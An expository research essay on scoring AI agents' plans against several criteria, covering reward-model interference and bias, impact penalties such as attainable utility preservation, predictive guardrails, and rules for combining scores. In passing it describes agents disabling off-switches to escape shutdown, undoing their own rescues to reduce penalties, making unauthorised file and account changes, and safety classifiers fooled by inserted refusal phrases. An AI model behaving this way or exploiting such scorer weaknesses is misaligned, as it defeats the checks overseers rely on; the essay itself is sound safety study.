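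Sharing a network across criteria can make it less accurate when the criteria require conflicting changes to its weights. *Uncovering Cross-Objective Interference in Multi-Objective Alignment* (2026) measured this in models that write answers. One model reached an accuracy of 0.535 in mathematics when trained on accuracy alone, but only 0.359 when trained on a weighted sum of several objectives. Interference may be milder in a scorer with several heads, because it can give one plan a high score for helpfulness and a low one for safety, while a model that writes answers has to meet every objective with a single answer. The result is still a reason to compare each head with a model trained only on that criterion.

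Separate networks avoid this interference but can still make the same mistakes. Dai and colleagues started both models from the same language model, LLaMA-7B, so both could inherit its errors. Even models from different developers are far from independent. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) finds that nine language-model judges together carried about as much information as two independent ones. *Jev-as-a-Reward* (2026) reports a blind spot that several safety judges share, and recommends audits that don't rely on the judges.

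### Does the score measure its own criterion?

A scorer labeled "safety" may have learned to score something else that goes along with safety in its training data. When two criteria nearly always rise and fall together, training does little to teach the scorer the difference. In *HelpSteer2* (2024), a widely used set of human ratings, correctness and helpfulness had a correlation of 0.94. *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026) scored 210 pieces of work on five criteria, and even the least correlated pair, factual accuracy and presentation, had a correlation of 0.45.

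Good work is often good in several ways, so a high correlation between scores doesn't prove that one has influenced another. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) tried to remove the correlation due to real quality from scores for student essays. The language-model judges still showed some halo, the tendency of one good impression to raise every rating. On two sets of essays that humans and models scored with the same scheme, no model showed more halo than the more halo-prone of the two human raters, so replacing the models with people would not have removed the halo.

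Asking one judge about all criteria at once creates leakage that is easier to measure. *Mitigating Rubric Interference in LLM Judges via On-Policy Self-Distillation* (2026) describes a test in which Qwen3-32B judged medical conversations, first with a separate call for each requirement and then with all the requirements together. The two methods gave the same verdict on 89 per cent of the requirements, but all the verdicts matched in only 36 per cent of the conversations. Repeating the same call gave nearly identical results, so random variation explains little of the difference. Training the judge to match its own verdicts from separate calls helped smaller models but not Qwen3-32B on the medical data. Separate calls are slower but probably worth the time for a safety veto.

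Scorers also respond to style. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) rewrote answers to make them longer, more list-like, more technical, more flattering or vaguer, while trying to keep everything else the same. On average, these features had a correlation of $+0.36$ with reward models' choices and $-0.12$ with human choices. The models' preferences, including those of language-model judges, conflicted with the human majority in 39.4 per cent of cases. This is partly due to the training labels. When only one of two training answers used a list, annotators had chosen it 65.5 per cent of the time. Adding training examples in which the padded or vague answer loses reduced the conflict only to 32.5 per cent.

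Safety scorers can also learn a shortcut, treating an answer as safe because it sounds like a refusal. *When Refusal Looks Safe* (Feng, Zang and colleagues, 2026) found that all 10,651 refusals of harmful requests in a common training set for safety classifiers were labelled "unharmful", so a classifier can do well on that data by recognising refusal wording. Feng and colleagues added refusal phrases to harmful answers without changing the rest of the text. For one classifier trained on this data, at least one of three phrases caused it to miss the harm in 37.7 per cent of harmful answers, compared with 0.7 per cent for neutral sentences. The phrases had little effect on two classifiers whose training data included more varied safe answers. Across seven vulnerable classifiers, suppressing a small set of internal components reduced the average failure rate from 16.4 to 3.4 per cent.

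A similar shortcut would be dangerous on the server. If most safe plans in the training data contain a sentence about checking with the owners, the scorer may reward that sentence even when the next command deletes the files. Developers can test for this by writing pairs of plans that differ only in the reassuring sentence, or only in the deletion. The safety score should hardly change for the first kind of pair and change a lot for the second.

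### Plans on paper and plans in practice

Nearly all of this evidence comes from written answers, where the annotator sees the very thing that the scorer has to judge. A plan is different, because the annotator reads a description and the harm happens later. With enough data, a scorer that learns from safety labels approaches the first of these quantities, while the developer wants the second:

$$P(\text{annotator marks unsafe} \mid \text{description}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad P(\text{harm} \mid \text{plan carried out}).$$

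Suppose five in every hundred plans to delete year-old files destroy something a colleague needs, but the plans' descriptions don't show this and annotators reject only one in a hundred. A scorer trained perfectly on their labels will put the risk at one per cent. Hiring more annotators won't correct this, because they all read the same descriptions.

Showing annotators a predicted outcome helps only if the world model predicts the harm. If the prediction leaves out the audit, the annotators won't know about it. Records of real outcomes don't rely on predictions, but they exist only for plans that someone carried out. Sensible operators would have stopped the most dangerous plans, so the scorer would have few examples of the plans that are most important to reject. A developer could therefore have annotators judge the plans that are too risky to run, and use real outcomes to check how often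 annotators are wrong about the others.

### Plans from a weaker planner

The plans in the training data also come from whatever planner existed at the time. A value function is especially sensitive to this because its estimates depend on the agent's policy. If the old planner always stopped after compressing the logs, the value function learns to score the state after compression as harmless, which is wrong for a new planner that goes on to delete the originals.

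Mahmoud and colleagues provide the closest measurement, again with written answers. They first tested their judges on answers from a model that had not yet trained on the judges' scores. GPT-4o-mini seemed usable, with 83 per cent agreement on medical questions. They then trained the model on GPT-4o-mini's verdicts and regularly checked the requirements that the judge had newly started to credit. All three reference models rejected 39 per cent of this new credit, by weight, early in training and 65 per cent by the end. With the stronger judge, the figure stayed between 15 and 21 per cent and showed no upward trend.

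So a test on the old model's answers did little to predict how the weaker judge would perform later. The judge's decline can't all come from unfamiliar answers, because the model was also learning what this judge would reward. A better planner that had never trained against the judge might cause a smaller decline.

To keep up with the model's changing answers, Dai and colleagues collected new ones from the latest model before each round, labelled them and retrained both scorers. Developers who give the server agent a stronger planner would need to do the same with its plans, and find annotators who can still work out what those plans would do.

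## Can a score for predicted impact cover what the other scores leave out?

Better training can make a scorer more accurate on its own criterion, but it can't add a criterion that nobody thought of. Hydra-MDP's successor ran red lights because no score covered them, and Byrnes's heroin plan would pass all five ratings because none concerns consent. Some researchers have therefore proposed penalizing an agent for how much it changes the world beyond its task, whatever the change is.

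### What an incomplete list can cost

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model an agent whose objective leaves out some of what people care about. The world has $L$ attributes, and people want more of each. All of them draw on limited resources, so once those are used up, more of one attribute means less of another. The agent's objective includes only $J < L$ of the attributes, which the agent measures perfectly and increases as far as it can.

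If this process settles on a final state, every unlisted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise a listed attribute. That would improve the objective, so the process would not have finished.

Their example is a system that recommends content. People value advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being, and total value is the sum of the four. Because attention and screen space are limited, the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers include only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. With invented starting values, and a floor of zero for each attribute, the system could go through these states:

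| State | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Objective | Total value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 | 1 | 7 | 7 | 2 | 16 |
| Midway | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| End | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 | 14.1 |

The objective rises throughout, while total value rises at first and then falls below its starting level. The loss stays small here because attributes cannot fall below zero. A second theorem shows that the loss can be arbitrarily large if an unlisted attribute can fall far enough. The theorem assumes, roughly, that pushing the world too far in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or undesirable.

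This result still holds with more scorers if even one attribute is missing. But it concerns an agent that optimises to the limit, and a planner that compares four plans may stop near the middle row. Lowering a quality also doesn't help the agent meet its objective unless the two compete for resources.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the problem disappears if the agent keeps every unlisted attribute at its starting value, since any gain in the objective is then a real gain. But in the table, diversity and well-being already use 98 of the 100 units, so the agent could not improve anything. It would do no harm, but it would never reach the best possible state, shown in the middle row. Under further assumptions, people can reach that state by regularly changing which attributes the agent may trade off. It is harder to get an agent to preserve a large set of qualities that nobody has listed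 for it.

### Baseline, deviation and weight

Impact measures try to approximate this by penalising change in general. In Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, the agent receives the following reward at each step:

$$r(s_t,a_t) - \beta\, d(s_{t+1};\,s'_{t+1})$$

Here $r$ is the task reward, and $s'$ is the baseline state to which the agent's actual state $s$ is compared. The deviation measure $d$ gives the size of the difference, and the penalty weight $\beta$ sets how much that difference counts. With a suitable weight, an agent will walk around a vase instead of breaking it to save a few steps, but will still break eggs when its task is to make an omelette.

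The baseline can be the starting state, the state that would exist if the agent had never acted, or the state that would exist if it had skipped only its latest action. Krakovna and colleagues call the last one the stepwise inaction baseline.

A simple deviation measure asks how hard it would be to return to the baseline. But once one vase is broken, return is impossible, so breaking a hundred more costs nothing extra. Relative reachability corrects this by averaging the loss of access over all possible states:

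$$d_{RR}(s;s') = \frac{1}{|\mathcal S|}\sum_{x\in\mathcal S}\max\big(R(s';x)-R(s;x),\,0\big)$$

$R(s;x)$ is higher the sooner the agent can get from $s$ to $x$, and zero if it can't get there. Each broken vase puts more states out of reach and raises the penalty. But the agent has to know how to get from every state to every other, which is impractical in a large world.

### Attainable utility preservation

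Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace the states with a set of auxiliary goals. The agent doesn't pursue these goals. It only estimates how well it could achieve each of them, and pays a penalty when an action changes that ability. They call the method attainable utility preservation, or AUP. With $n$ auxiliary goals, a simple version of the reward is

$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \frac{\lambda}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\big|Q_i(s,a)-Q_i(s,\varnothing)\big|$$

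$R$ is the task reward, $\varnothing$ means doing nothing, and $\lambda$ is the penalty weight. $Q_i(s,a)$ is the total future reward the agent could collect for goal $i$ if it took action $a$ now and then pursued that goal as well as possible. To keep the penalty from depending on the units of the auxiliary rewards, the original version also divides it by the total value attainable after doing nothing.

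Suppose a crate blocks a robot's way. The robot can push it into a corner, from which nobody can retrieve it, or push it aside and take a slightly longer route. With three invented auxiliary goals, the attainable values might be:

| Auxiliary goal | Do nothing | Push into corner | Push aside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crate by the left wall | 0.8 | 0 | 0.7 |
| Crate in the middle | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| Robot at the door | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

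Pushing the crate into the corner changes the values by 0.8, 0.6 and 0.1, an average of 0.5. If the task reward is 1 and $\lambda = 1$, the total for this action is $1 - 0.5 = 0.5$. Pushing the crate aside has a task reward of 0.9 and changes the values by 0.07 on average, so its total is 0.83. The robot therefore pushes the crate aside, which leaves it usable. With $\lambda = 0.1$, the totals are 0.95 for the corner and 0.89 for pushing the crate aside, so the robot pushes the crate into the corner.

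The penalty for the corner includes the robot's improved access to the door. Turner and colleagues penalise improvements as well as losses to discourage the agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing would lead to shutdown, escaping shutdown improves the agent's prospects for almost every goal, so a penalty on losses alone would not deter it.

Turner and colleagues generated the auxiliary goals at random, on the assumption that different goals often depend on the same things. A robot that breaks factory equipment, for instance, makes it harder to manufacture many different products. They tested the method in five small grid worlds, each with one possible side effect. In the crate world, as few as five random goals were enough to prevent the damage. An AUP agent that planned nine steps ahead with a perfect model passed all five tests. An agent using relative reachability as first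 published failed two, disabling the off-switch in one and putting a rescued vase back in danger in the other. They attribute the difference to AUP's baseline and its use of absolute change, and expect relative reachability to pass with the same baseline and absolute change.

### The SafeLife experiments

*SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test, with worlds based on Conway's Game of Life. Cells on a grid live or die depending on their neighbours, so a small disturbance can spread. According to the paper, both methods needed more research before they could work in large, changing worlds.

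*Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments* (Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli, 2020) adapted AUP to these worlds. The agent earned rewards for creating grey cells in marked areas or removing red ones. The reward did not depend on green cells, which represented everything the designers had left out. The side-effect score measured how much the final pattern of green cells differed from the one that would have developed without the agent.

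The researchers used a single auxiliary goal, generated automatically rather than chosen by hand. In the standard set-up, the agent first explored at random for 100,000 steps, and a network learned to compress the agent's observations into one number. The auxiliary goal was to make that number large. The agent spent a million steps learning how well it could achieve this goal, then trained on the task with the penalty for 3.9 million more. The table compares it with an agent that used the same learning algorithm, PPO, without a penalty.

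| Task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Task reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells, still world | 28% | Higher |
| Create cells, still world with more green cells | 63% | Lower |
| Create cells, world with random new growth | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells, still world | About 75% | About equal |

A cruder agent was penalized for every cell that differed from its starting state. It caused fewer side effects than AUP on two of the still tasks, but earned less reward on all four tasks. AUP's advantage was clearest in the world with random growth, which changed even without the agent, because the cruder agent usually earned no reward there.

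The higher rewards don't prove that agents can avoid side effects without giving up reward, because the penalty may have made the tasks easier to learn. When the researchers tested the agents in their training worlds, side effects tended to increase with the number of worlds, although the AUP agent still caused fewer than the agent without a penalty. Four or eight auxiliary goals worked worse than one, which surprised the researchers, and they could not fully explain it. When they raised the penalty weight far enough, the agent stopped moving.

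### Predicting side effects on computers and in homes

Recent systems usually predict what an action will lead to and judge whether that outcome is risky. *SeerGuard* (2026) does this for agents that operate phones, and also screens the user's instruction. *WAtcher* (Shan, Ma and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for robots. It generates low-resolution video of the predicted result of each candidate action, and a trained scorer allows the action only if the risk is below a threshold. If no candidate passes, the robot retreats. Shan and colleagues report that this prevented toppling in tests with a robot arm.

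These scorers are narrower than AUP because they are built to detect kinds of harm that someone has already described. The scorer in *WAtcher* learned from labelled hazards. A failure analysis in *SafePred* found that its predictions help only as far as the model reasons well and the written safety policy is good. The scorers can therefore miss a harm that the policy or the labels leave out, even when the world model predicts it correctly.

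*Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* measured how well seven language models predict risk, using recorded runs of office-style digital work and household tasks. The models had to predict whether an action, or one several steps later, would be risky, and which rules it would break. They often had high overall accuracy despite missing many risks, because most actions were harmless. If five actions in a hundred are risky, a model that never warns is right 95 per cent of the time. Predictions were also much less reliable for later steps, where a warning would be most useful.

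In the same study, the researchers then blocked actions predicted to be unsafe. For GLM-5.3-Flash, this raised the safety score on digital work from 64.4 to 74.5 but lowered task completion from 85.7 to 77.3. On household tasks, the share of runs confirmed to be safe and successful fell from 28.3 to 21.2 per cent for GLM-5.3-Flash but rose from 20.4 to 33.0 per cent for Gemini-3.7-Flash. Some safety gains persisted after the researchers corrupted the predictions, so part of the benefit may come from making the agent reconsider, regardless of what is predicted.

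Better labels would help, but people also struggle to foresee side effects. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 207 incidents and exploits in which agents damaged or leaked files. In 42 per cent of them, the harm reached beyond the project the agent was working on. The study concludes that neither users nor agents can reliably tell what a command will do to a file system.

One way to get clearer labels is to score something narrower than the size of a change. *POLAR* (2026) scores how far an agent could undo or compensate for a command. A command with an exact inverse gets full marks, apart from a weighting factor, while one that can only be compensated for loses marks in proportion to what remains lost. Irreversible actions and effects on the outside world score zero. *POLAR* derives these scores from annotated relations between commands and compares them with the answers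 of a language model that only labels commands "reversible" or "irreversible".

*Task Success Is Not Enough* (2026) instead tests whether the user authorised each change. It gave 11 language models 201 tasks involving email, calendars and support tickets, and a program compared every change with those the user had permitted. In 12.8 per cent of the runs that achieved the goal, the agent also made an unauthorised change. Many of these runs involved ambiguous requests, where the agent should have asked a question first. On clear requests, the rate was 4.1 per cent.

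These labels are exact, so a scorer could learn from them, but they don't measure impact in the earlier sense. Moving a meeting for a hundred people is a large change, but it may be exactly what the user asked for. Forwarding the wrong email when two have the same subject changes very little on the computer but can do serious damage.

### Trouble with the baseline

An impact penalty can itself create bad incentives, depending on the baseline it measures change against. Krakovna and colleagues give the example of a sushi restaurant where a conveyor belt carries a dish to a hungry customer. If the baseline is the starting state, the customer eating the sushi counts as an irreversible change, so the agent takes the dish off the belt to prevent it.

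Comparing the outcome with a world in which the agent never acted solves that problem but can lead the agent to undo its own work. Suppose a vase is about to fall off a conveyor belt and the agent earns a reward for rescuing it. The vase would have broken without the agent, so it counts as a deviation for as long as it stays intact. The agent can collect its reward and then put the vase back on the belt to reduce the penalty.

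The stepwise inaction baseline removes this incentive because the agent incurs a penalty for each change only once, when it makes the change. But it can miss delayed effects. If the agent puts a vase on the belt, the vase is still intact one step later, and by the time it breaks, the broken vase is part of the new baseline. The remedy is to simulate what would happen if the agent did nothing from then on, both with and without its latest action, which again depends on the world model. The stepwise baseline also gives the agent little reason to repair damage it has already done, since AUP penalizes the repair as another change.

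All of this assumes that doing nothing is possible and harmless. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that some environments have no such action. For a car on a motorway, doing nothing could mean either holding the current speed or letting go of the controls.

### Small steps and useful changes

An agent might also cause a large change through many small ones. If a rule allows any action with a penalty below 0.05, a hundred actions at 0.04 each will pass, although their penalties add up to 4. AUP accounts for this by subtracting every penalty from the total reward, but that works only if each penalty captures its step's real contribution. In one off-switch example from the 2019 paper, comparing just one step ahead gives a penalty of 1 for disabling the switch, whereas comparing with actual shutdown would give 250 at the discount factor used in the tests. The guardrail study points to the same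 weakness in current agents, since violations still occurred later in the run even when a sandbox had confirmed the prediction for an individual action.

A planner could avoid this by comparing the whole plan with doing nothing throughout. That would catch the accumulated change, but it would also bring back the incentive to rescue the vase and then put it back on the belt.

Penalising change also discourages improvements. The usual remedy, a task reward large enough to outweigh the penalty, works for changes the designers asked for, as with the omelette, but not for useful ones they forgot to reward. In one of the 2019 grid worlds, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the correct behaviour is to leave it alone because the agent should not interfere with people's work. The same penalty would discourage the agent from stopping a pallet that was about to injure someone.

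### One criterion or a summary of many

Krakovna and colleagues show that relative reachability and AUP are both cases of one general formula:

$$d(s;s') = \sum_x w_x\, f\big(V_x(s')-V_x(s)\big)$$

Each $x$ is a source of value, $V_x$ measures how much of that value is attainable, $w_x$ is its weight, and $f$ determines whether gains count as well as losses. The sources of value are states the agent might want to reach in relative reachability, and auxiliary goals in AUP. Impact in this sense summarizes many values, and someone has to choose which ones to include, even if only by choosing how to generate random goals.

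*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (Overman and Bayati, 2026) replaces the auxiliary goals of attainable utility preservation (AUP) with any set of scorers, such as small language models that judge safety or scope. The penalty adds up the absolute differences between each scorer's rating of a plan and its rating of a cautious default action. This makes the idea much easier to apply to language-model agents, which rarely come with value functions for a set of auxiliary goals. It also loses part of AUP's appeal, because a harm that none of the scorers responds to adds nothing to the penalty. Because the differences are absolute, the formula also penalizes a plan that every scorer rates as safer than the default.

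A developer could train a single network to predict the total, but the total hides important differences. With ten equally weighted goals, eliminating any chance of achieving one can give the same penalty as reducing the chance of achieving each by a tenth. The SafeLife result is the best evidence that a few values can stand in for many, but it comes from a world where most harm consists of destroying patterns. An agent can also harm other people without reducing what it can achieve itself. For example, the server agent could delete the files needed for the audit without making any of its own auxiliary goals harder, or leak a password without changing any files.

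An impact score is therefore most useful for detecting destruction and lost options, including some that nobody listed in advance. Authorisation and confidentiality need separate scorers. Reversibility probably does too, since it is easier to label than overall impact.

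## How should the separate scores be combined into one choice?

Each scorer, whether for authorisation, confidentiality or reversibility, gives the server agent another number for every plan, but the agent can carry out only one plan. Four sensible rules for combining the scores in the server table lead to four different plans. No rule will help, however, if separate scores can't express the overall judgement.

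### When an overall judgement is a sum

Suppose someone can rank all possible plans, and a list of levels $x_1,\dots,x_n$, one for each criterion, tells that person everything relevant about a plan. The ranking splits into separate scores without loss if there are functions $v_i$ such that

$$x \text{ is at least as good as } y \iff \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(x_i) \ge \sum_{i=1}^{n} v_i(y_i).$$

The main requirement is preferential independence. If two plans have the same scores on some of the criteria, those scores must not affect which plan the person prefers. Someone who prefers the more helpful of two plans when both score 0.8 for safety must still prefer it when both score 0.3.

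The economist Gérard Debreu proved in 1960 that, with three or more criteria, independence for every group of criteria is roughly enough to guarantee such a sum. Ralph Keeney and Howard Raiffa turned the result into a practical method in their 1976 book *Decisions with Multiple Objectives*. *Conjoint Measurement Tools for MCDM*, an introduction to the theory by Bouyssou and Pirlot, lists the remaining conditions. The person's ranking must be complete and consistent, and at least three criteria must matter. It must be possible to offset a change on one criterion exactly with a change on another, at least within limits, and no difference can be infinitely large compared with another. With only two criteria, trade-offs made at different levels must also meet a specific consistency condition.

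The functions $v_i$ can be curved, so an improvement in safety from 0.3 to 0.5 can count for much more than one from 0.7 to 0.9. Multiplying positive scores also fits the theorem, because logarithms turn a product into a sum. NAVSIM's formula stops fitting when a factor reaches zero, because extra progress then makes no difference.

Independence can easily fail on the server. Suppose the agent intends to delete old files, and one scorer checks whether it notifies the owners while another checks how long it waits. If the owners know about the deletion, waiting a week is better than deleting at once because they have time to object. If they don't know, waiting only keeps the disk full for another week. A sum gets the first comparison right only if $v(\text{wait}) > v(\text{delete now})$, and the second only if the opposite holds. No weights can fix this, however accurate the scorers are. Bouyssou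 and Pirlot give the example of a diner who wants red wine with beef and white wine with fish.

They note that many authors blame such failures on badly chosen criteria. In this case, a developer could replace the two scorers with one that estimates the chance that an owner can stop a mistaken deletion and another that estimates how soon the agent frees the space. But someone first has to notice that the original criteria interact. Even discarding a plan that looks worse on every criterion assumes that the criteria are independent, because otherwise what counts as worse on one criterion can depend on the others.

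Developers can test for the problem by asking people to compare plans. Each answer gives an inequality between the unknown values $v_i$. Linear programming, a standard method for solving such systems, can find values that satisfy all the inequalities or show that none exist. The test also detects conflicts that can remain when independence holds but the list of options is short. In an example from Bouyssou and Pirlot, one criterion has levels $a$, $b$ and $c$, and the other has $d$, $e$ and $f$. Someone ranks $af$ above $be$ and $be$ above $cd$, so a sum would need $v(a)+v(f) > v(c)+v(d)$. They also rank $ce$ above $bf$ and $bd$ above $ae$. Adding the inequalities from these last two rankings and cancelling the common terms gives $v(c)+v(d) > v(a)+v(f)$, which contradicts the first result.

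Even when a sum exists, its weights still have to be determined. Bouyssou and Pirlot call it a common but critical mistake to ask which criterion is more important, because the answer depends on how much of each is at stake. It is better to ask how much of one criterion would make up for a given loss on another. In their example, a consultant choosing an office would accept a commute five minutes longer to have eight percentage points more of his clients nearby, and would pay about $250 more a month for a telephone and fax. He makes such exchanges on paper until the offices are equal on one criterion after another and the best choice is obvious, without ever having to state a weight.

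A server's owner could similarly say how many extra gigabytes would justify an hour of downtime. The owner would find it much harder to say how much helpfulness would justify losing 0.1 on the safety score, because few people know what a loss of 0.1 means in practice. Trade-offs between real quantities are easier to judge, though Bouyssou and Pirlot warn that cognitive biases can still affect the answers.

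### Scorers that expect to be in charge

When scorers estimate what will happen long after the first action, adding their estimates is correct only if they all assume the same future behaviour. *Q-Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Russell and Zimdars, 2003) showed this for the design described earlier, in which an arbitrator adds up the values that subagents report.

If every subagent bases its value $Q_j$ on what the whole agent will do under its actual policy $\pi$, the sum is exact:

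$$Q^{\pi}(s,a) = \sum_j Q_j^{\pi}(s,a).$$

Ordinary Q-learning breaks this equation because each subagent assumes that it will be in charge from then on. For a next state $s'$, the sum of these separate hopes can exceed anything the agent can achieve:

$$\sum_j \max_{a'} Q_j(s',a') \;\ge\; \max_{a'} \sum_j Q_j(s',a').$$

*Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (Laroche, Fatemi and colleagues, 2017) shows how this can paralyse an agent. Suppose the server agent can delete some old files, which earns 1 point for helpfulness, or seal them in an archive for the auditors, which earns 1 point for safety. It can only ever do one of these, but it can also wait a day. With a discount factor of 0.9, the helpfulness scorer gives waiting 0.9 because its estimate assumes the agent will delete the files tomorrow, and the safety scorer gives it 0.9 because its estimate assumes the agent will seal them tomorrow.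 Waiting therefore totals 1.8, while each real action totals 1. The scores are the same the next day, so the agent waits forever and earns nothing.

Random variation in the agent's choices does not solve this. Laroche and colleagues prove that the trap can't occur if no scorer ever rates an action as worse than losing one turn, but this condition is rarely met, because a robot that moves toward one goal often moves away from another.

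Russell and Zimdars instead train each scorer with Sarsa, an algorithm that updates its estimate using the action the agent actually takes next. They show that this leads to the best overall policy. Laroche and colleagues add that if every scorer receives the complete state, the separate updates add up exactly to one Q-learning update for the total reward. If each scorer receives only part of the state, learning may never converge. In a simplified Pac-Man game, scorers trained as if each controlled the agent became very unstable when the researchers added noise. Scorers that predicted the whole agent's behaviour achieved similar scores without this instability.

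This makes it harder to add or replace one scorer without changing the others. For example, if developers add a veto on deletion, they may have to retrain the helpfulness scorer even though its criterion hasn't changed.

### Four rules and four choices

The next table applies four rules to the server plans. The first two columns are weighted sums. For Plan A, equal weights give $0.95 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 2.10$, and doubling the weight on helpfulness gives $2 \times 0.95 + 0.55 + 0.60 = 3.05$. The third column is each plan's lowest score. In the last column, the agent picks the most helpful plan among those that score at least 0.7 for safety and 0.5 for low impact.

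| Plan | Equal weights | Helpfulness doubled | Worst score | Floors, then helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: delete old files | 2.10 | **3.05** | 0.55 | Rejected |
| B: compress logs | 2.15 | 2.85 | **0.65** | 0.70 |
| C: ask the owners | **2.30** | 2.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| D: slower storage | 2.02 | 2.82 | 0.50 | **0.80** |

Each plan beats every other plan on at least one of the three criteria, so none is obviously inferior. The choice depends on how each rule trades off the criteria.

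A weighted sum needs a common unit, so that a developer can say how many points of helpfulness are worth one point of safety. It doesn't need a common zero, because adding 10 to every plan's safety score raises every total equally and leaves the ranking unchanged. This suits reward models trained on comparisons, whose scores have no fixed zero.

A small change in the weights can switch the agent to a very different plan. If safety and impact keep a weight of 1, Plan C (asking the owners) wins until the weight on helpfulness reaches about 1.36, and then Plan A (deleting their files) wins. The compromises, Plans B and D, never win.

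Putting the scores on a common scale can also change the choice. Suppose a developer rescales each column so that the worst plan on the list gets 0 and the best gets 1. With equal weights, Plan C still wins, with 2.00 against 1.50 for Plan B. Then the planner adds a plan to wipe the disk, which scores 1 for helpfulness and 0 for everything else. Nobody would choose that plan, but it changes the range of every column, and Plan A now wins with 2.13 against 2.00 for Plan C. Developers can avoid this by using a large set of plans to fix the scale in advance.

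The biggest weakness of a weighted sum is that high scores on some criteria can make up for a very low score on another, as already seen in the averaged ratings of Gao's home robot.

**Trade-offs that no weighted sum can select.** Consider only helpfulness and safety, and suppose the planner proposes Plan E, which asks the owners but deletes the files if nobody answers within a day. It scores 0.65 for helpfulness and 0.70 for safety. Plan A scores 0.95 and 0.55, and Plan C scores 0.40 and 0.95. Neither beats Plan E on both criteria, so E is a real compromise. If helpfulness has weight $w$ and safety has $1-w$, the totals are

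$$A = 0.55 + 0.40w,\qquad C = 0.95 - 0.55w,\qquad E = 0.70 - 0.05w.$$

Plan A matches or beats E whenever $w$ is at least one third, and Plan C does so whenever $w$ is at most one half. Those ranges cover every possible weight, so no weighted sum makes E the sole winner. On a graph of the two criteria, E lies below the straight line between A and C, so at least one of those two plans always has a higher weighted sum than E.

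The agent can select Plan E by choosing the plan whose lowest weighted score is highest. If it divides helpfulness by 0.65 and safety by 0.70, E gets 1 on both, while A gets 0.79 for safety and C gets 0.62 for helpfulness. Dividing by a plan's own scores in this way can select any plan with positive scores that no other plan matches or beats on every criterion. *Scalarizing Multi-Objective Robot Planning Problems Using Weighted Maximization* (Wilde, Smith and Alonso-Mora, 2024) applies the corresponding rule to robots, choosing the plan whose largest weighted cost is lowest.

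**Choosing the plan with the best worst score**, also known as maximin, prevents high helpfulness from making up for a low safety score. But it requires more than a common unit, because a 0.65 for impact has to be exactly as bad as a 0.65 for safety. If a strict helpfulness scorer gave every plan 0.2 less, any weighted sum would still choose the same plan. The worst-score rule would switch from Plan B, whose lowest score would fall to 0.50, to Plan A, whose lowest would stay at 0.55. Reward models trained only on comparisons are therefore unsuitable for this rule until someone calibrates their scores.

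The rule also uses only each plan's lowest score. If Plan B's safety score fell from 0.80 to 0.66, the agent would still pick it. With dozens of criteria, a single unreliable scorer that often returns low values could determine most choices.

Averaging scores over uncertain outcomes can also hide a failure. Suppose a plan has an even chance of being perfectly helpful but completely unsafe, and an even chance of the reverse. Its expected score is 0.5 on both criteria, so its worst expected score is 0.5, even though one criterion is certain to score zero. To detect this, the agent has to find the worst score within each predicted outcome before averaging.

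**Soft maximin.** Smith, Klassert and Pihlakas (2023), in *Using soft maximin for risk averse multi-objective decision-making*, look for a compromise between a sum and the worst score. Their most successful rule transforms each score before adding them:

$$f(x) = \begin{cases} \ln(1+x) & \text{if } x > 0 \\ 1 - e^{-x} & \text{if } x \le 0 \end{cases}$$

Gains count for less and less as they grow, while losses count for more and more. Everything therefore depends on where zero is and how large a unit is. If the agent applies the formula directly to the server scores, they are all positive and fairly close together, so Plan C wins just as it does with equal weights. Now suppose a developer decides that 0.6 is barely acceptable on every criterion and counts each 0.1 above or below it as one unit:

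| Plan | Helpfulness | Safety | Low impact | Plain sum | Soft maximin |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3.5 | −0.5 | 0 | 3.0 | 0.86 |
| B | 1.0 | 2.0 | 0.5 | 3.5 | **2.20** |
| C | −2.0 | 3.5 | 3.5 | **5.0** | −3.38 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.2 | −1.0 | 2.2 | 0.17 |

Plan B now wins because Plan C's low helpfulness takes 6.4 points off its total. A single gain would have to be nearly 600 units to offset that. Soft maximin still permits trade-offs in principle, but a mistaken score far below zero can rule out a good plan almost as firmly as a veto.

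Smith and colleagues tested soft maximin in small grid worlds against an agent that had to reach a safety threshold before its task reward counted. In a world with breakable bottles, the threshold agent sometimes stopped making progress, apparently because every action that would finish the task risked dropping a bottle. The soft-maximin agent made fewer mistakes while learning, although both eventually performed about equally well. The threshold agent did better in a world where it had to push a box. When the researchers changed the scale of the safety reward, soft maximin did better in 5 of 16 tests and worse in 2, so its advantage was modest.

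The agent can also use the two rules to decide when to ask a person for help. It should ask if the cautious rule vetoes the action that a plain sum would choose and no other usable plan remains. If the rules agree, it doesn't need to ask.

**Floors and strict priority.** Developers can set a floor, such as a minimum safety score of 0.7, without deciding how much helpfulness that safety is worth. However, the score must have a fixed meaning, like the one from Dai and colleagues' cost model. Extra safety above the floor counts for nothing, so Plan C's safety score of 0.95 gives it no advantage over Plan D's 0.72.

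Plan D passes so narrowly that raising the impact floor from 0.50 to 0.51 would eliminate it and make Plan B the winner. Lowering the safety floor to 0.55 would instead let Plan A pass and win. The floors need some margin for error because the scores are estimates, and a planner that searches hard may find plans that pass only because of a scoring error. The agent also needs a fallback for when no plan passes. SafeDreamer chooses the least harmful sequences, but the server agent could ask the owner.

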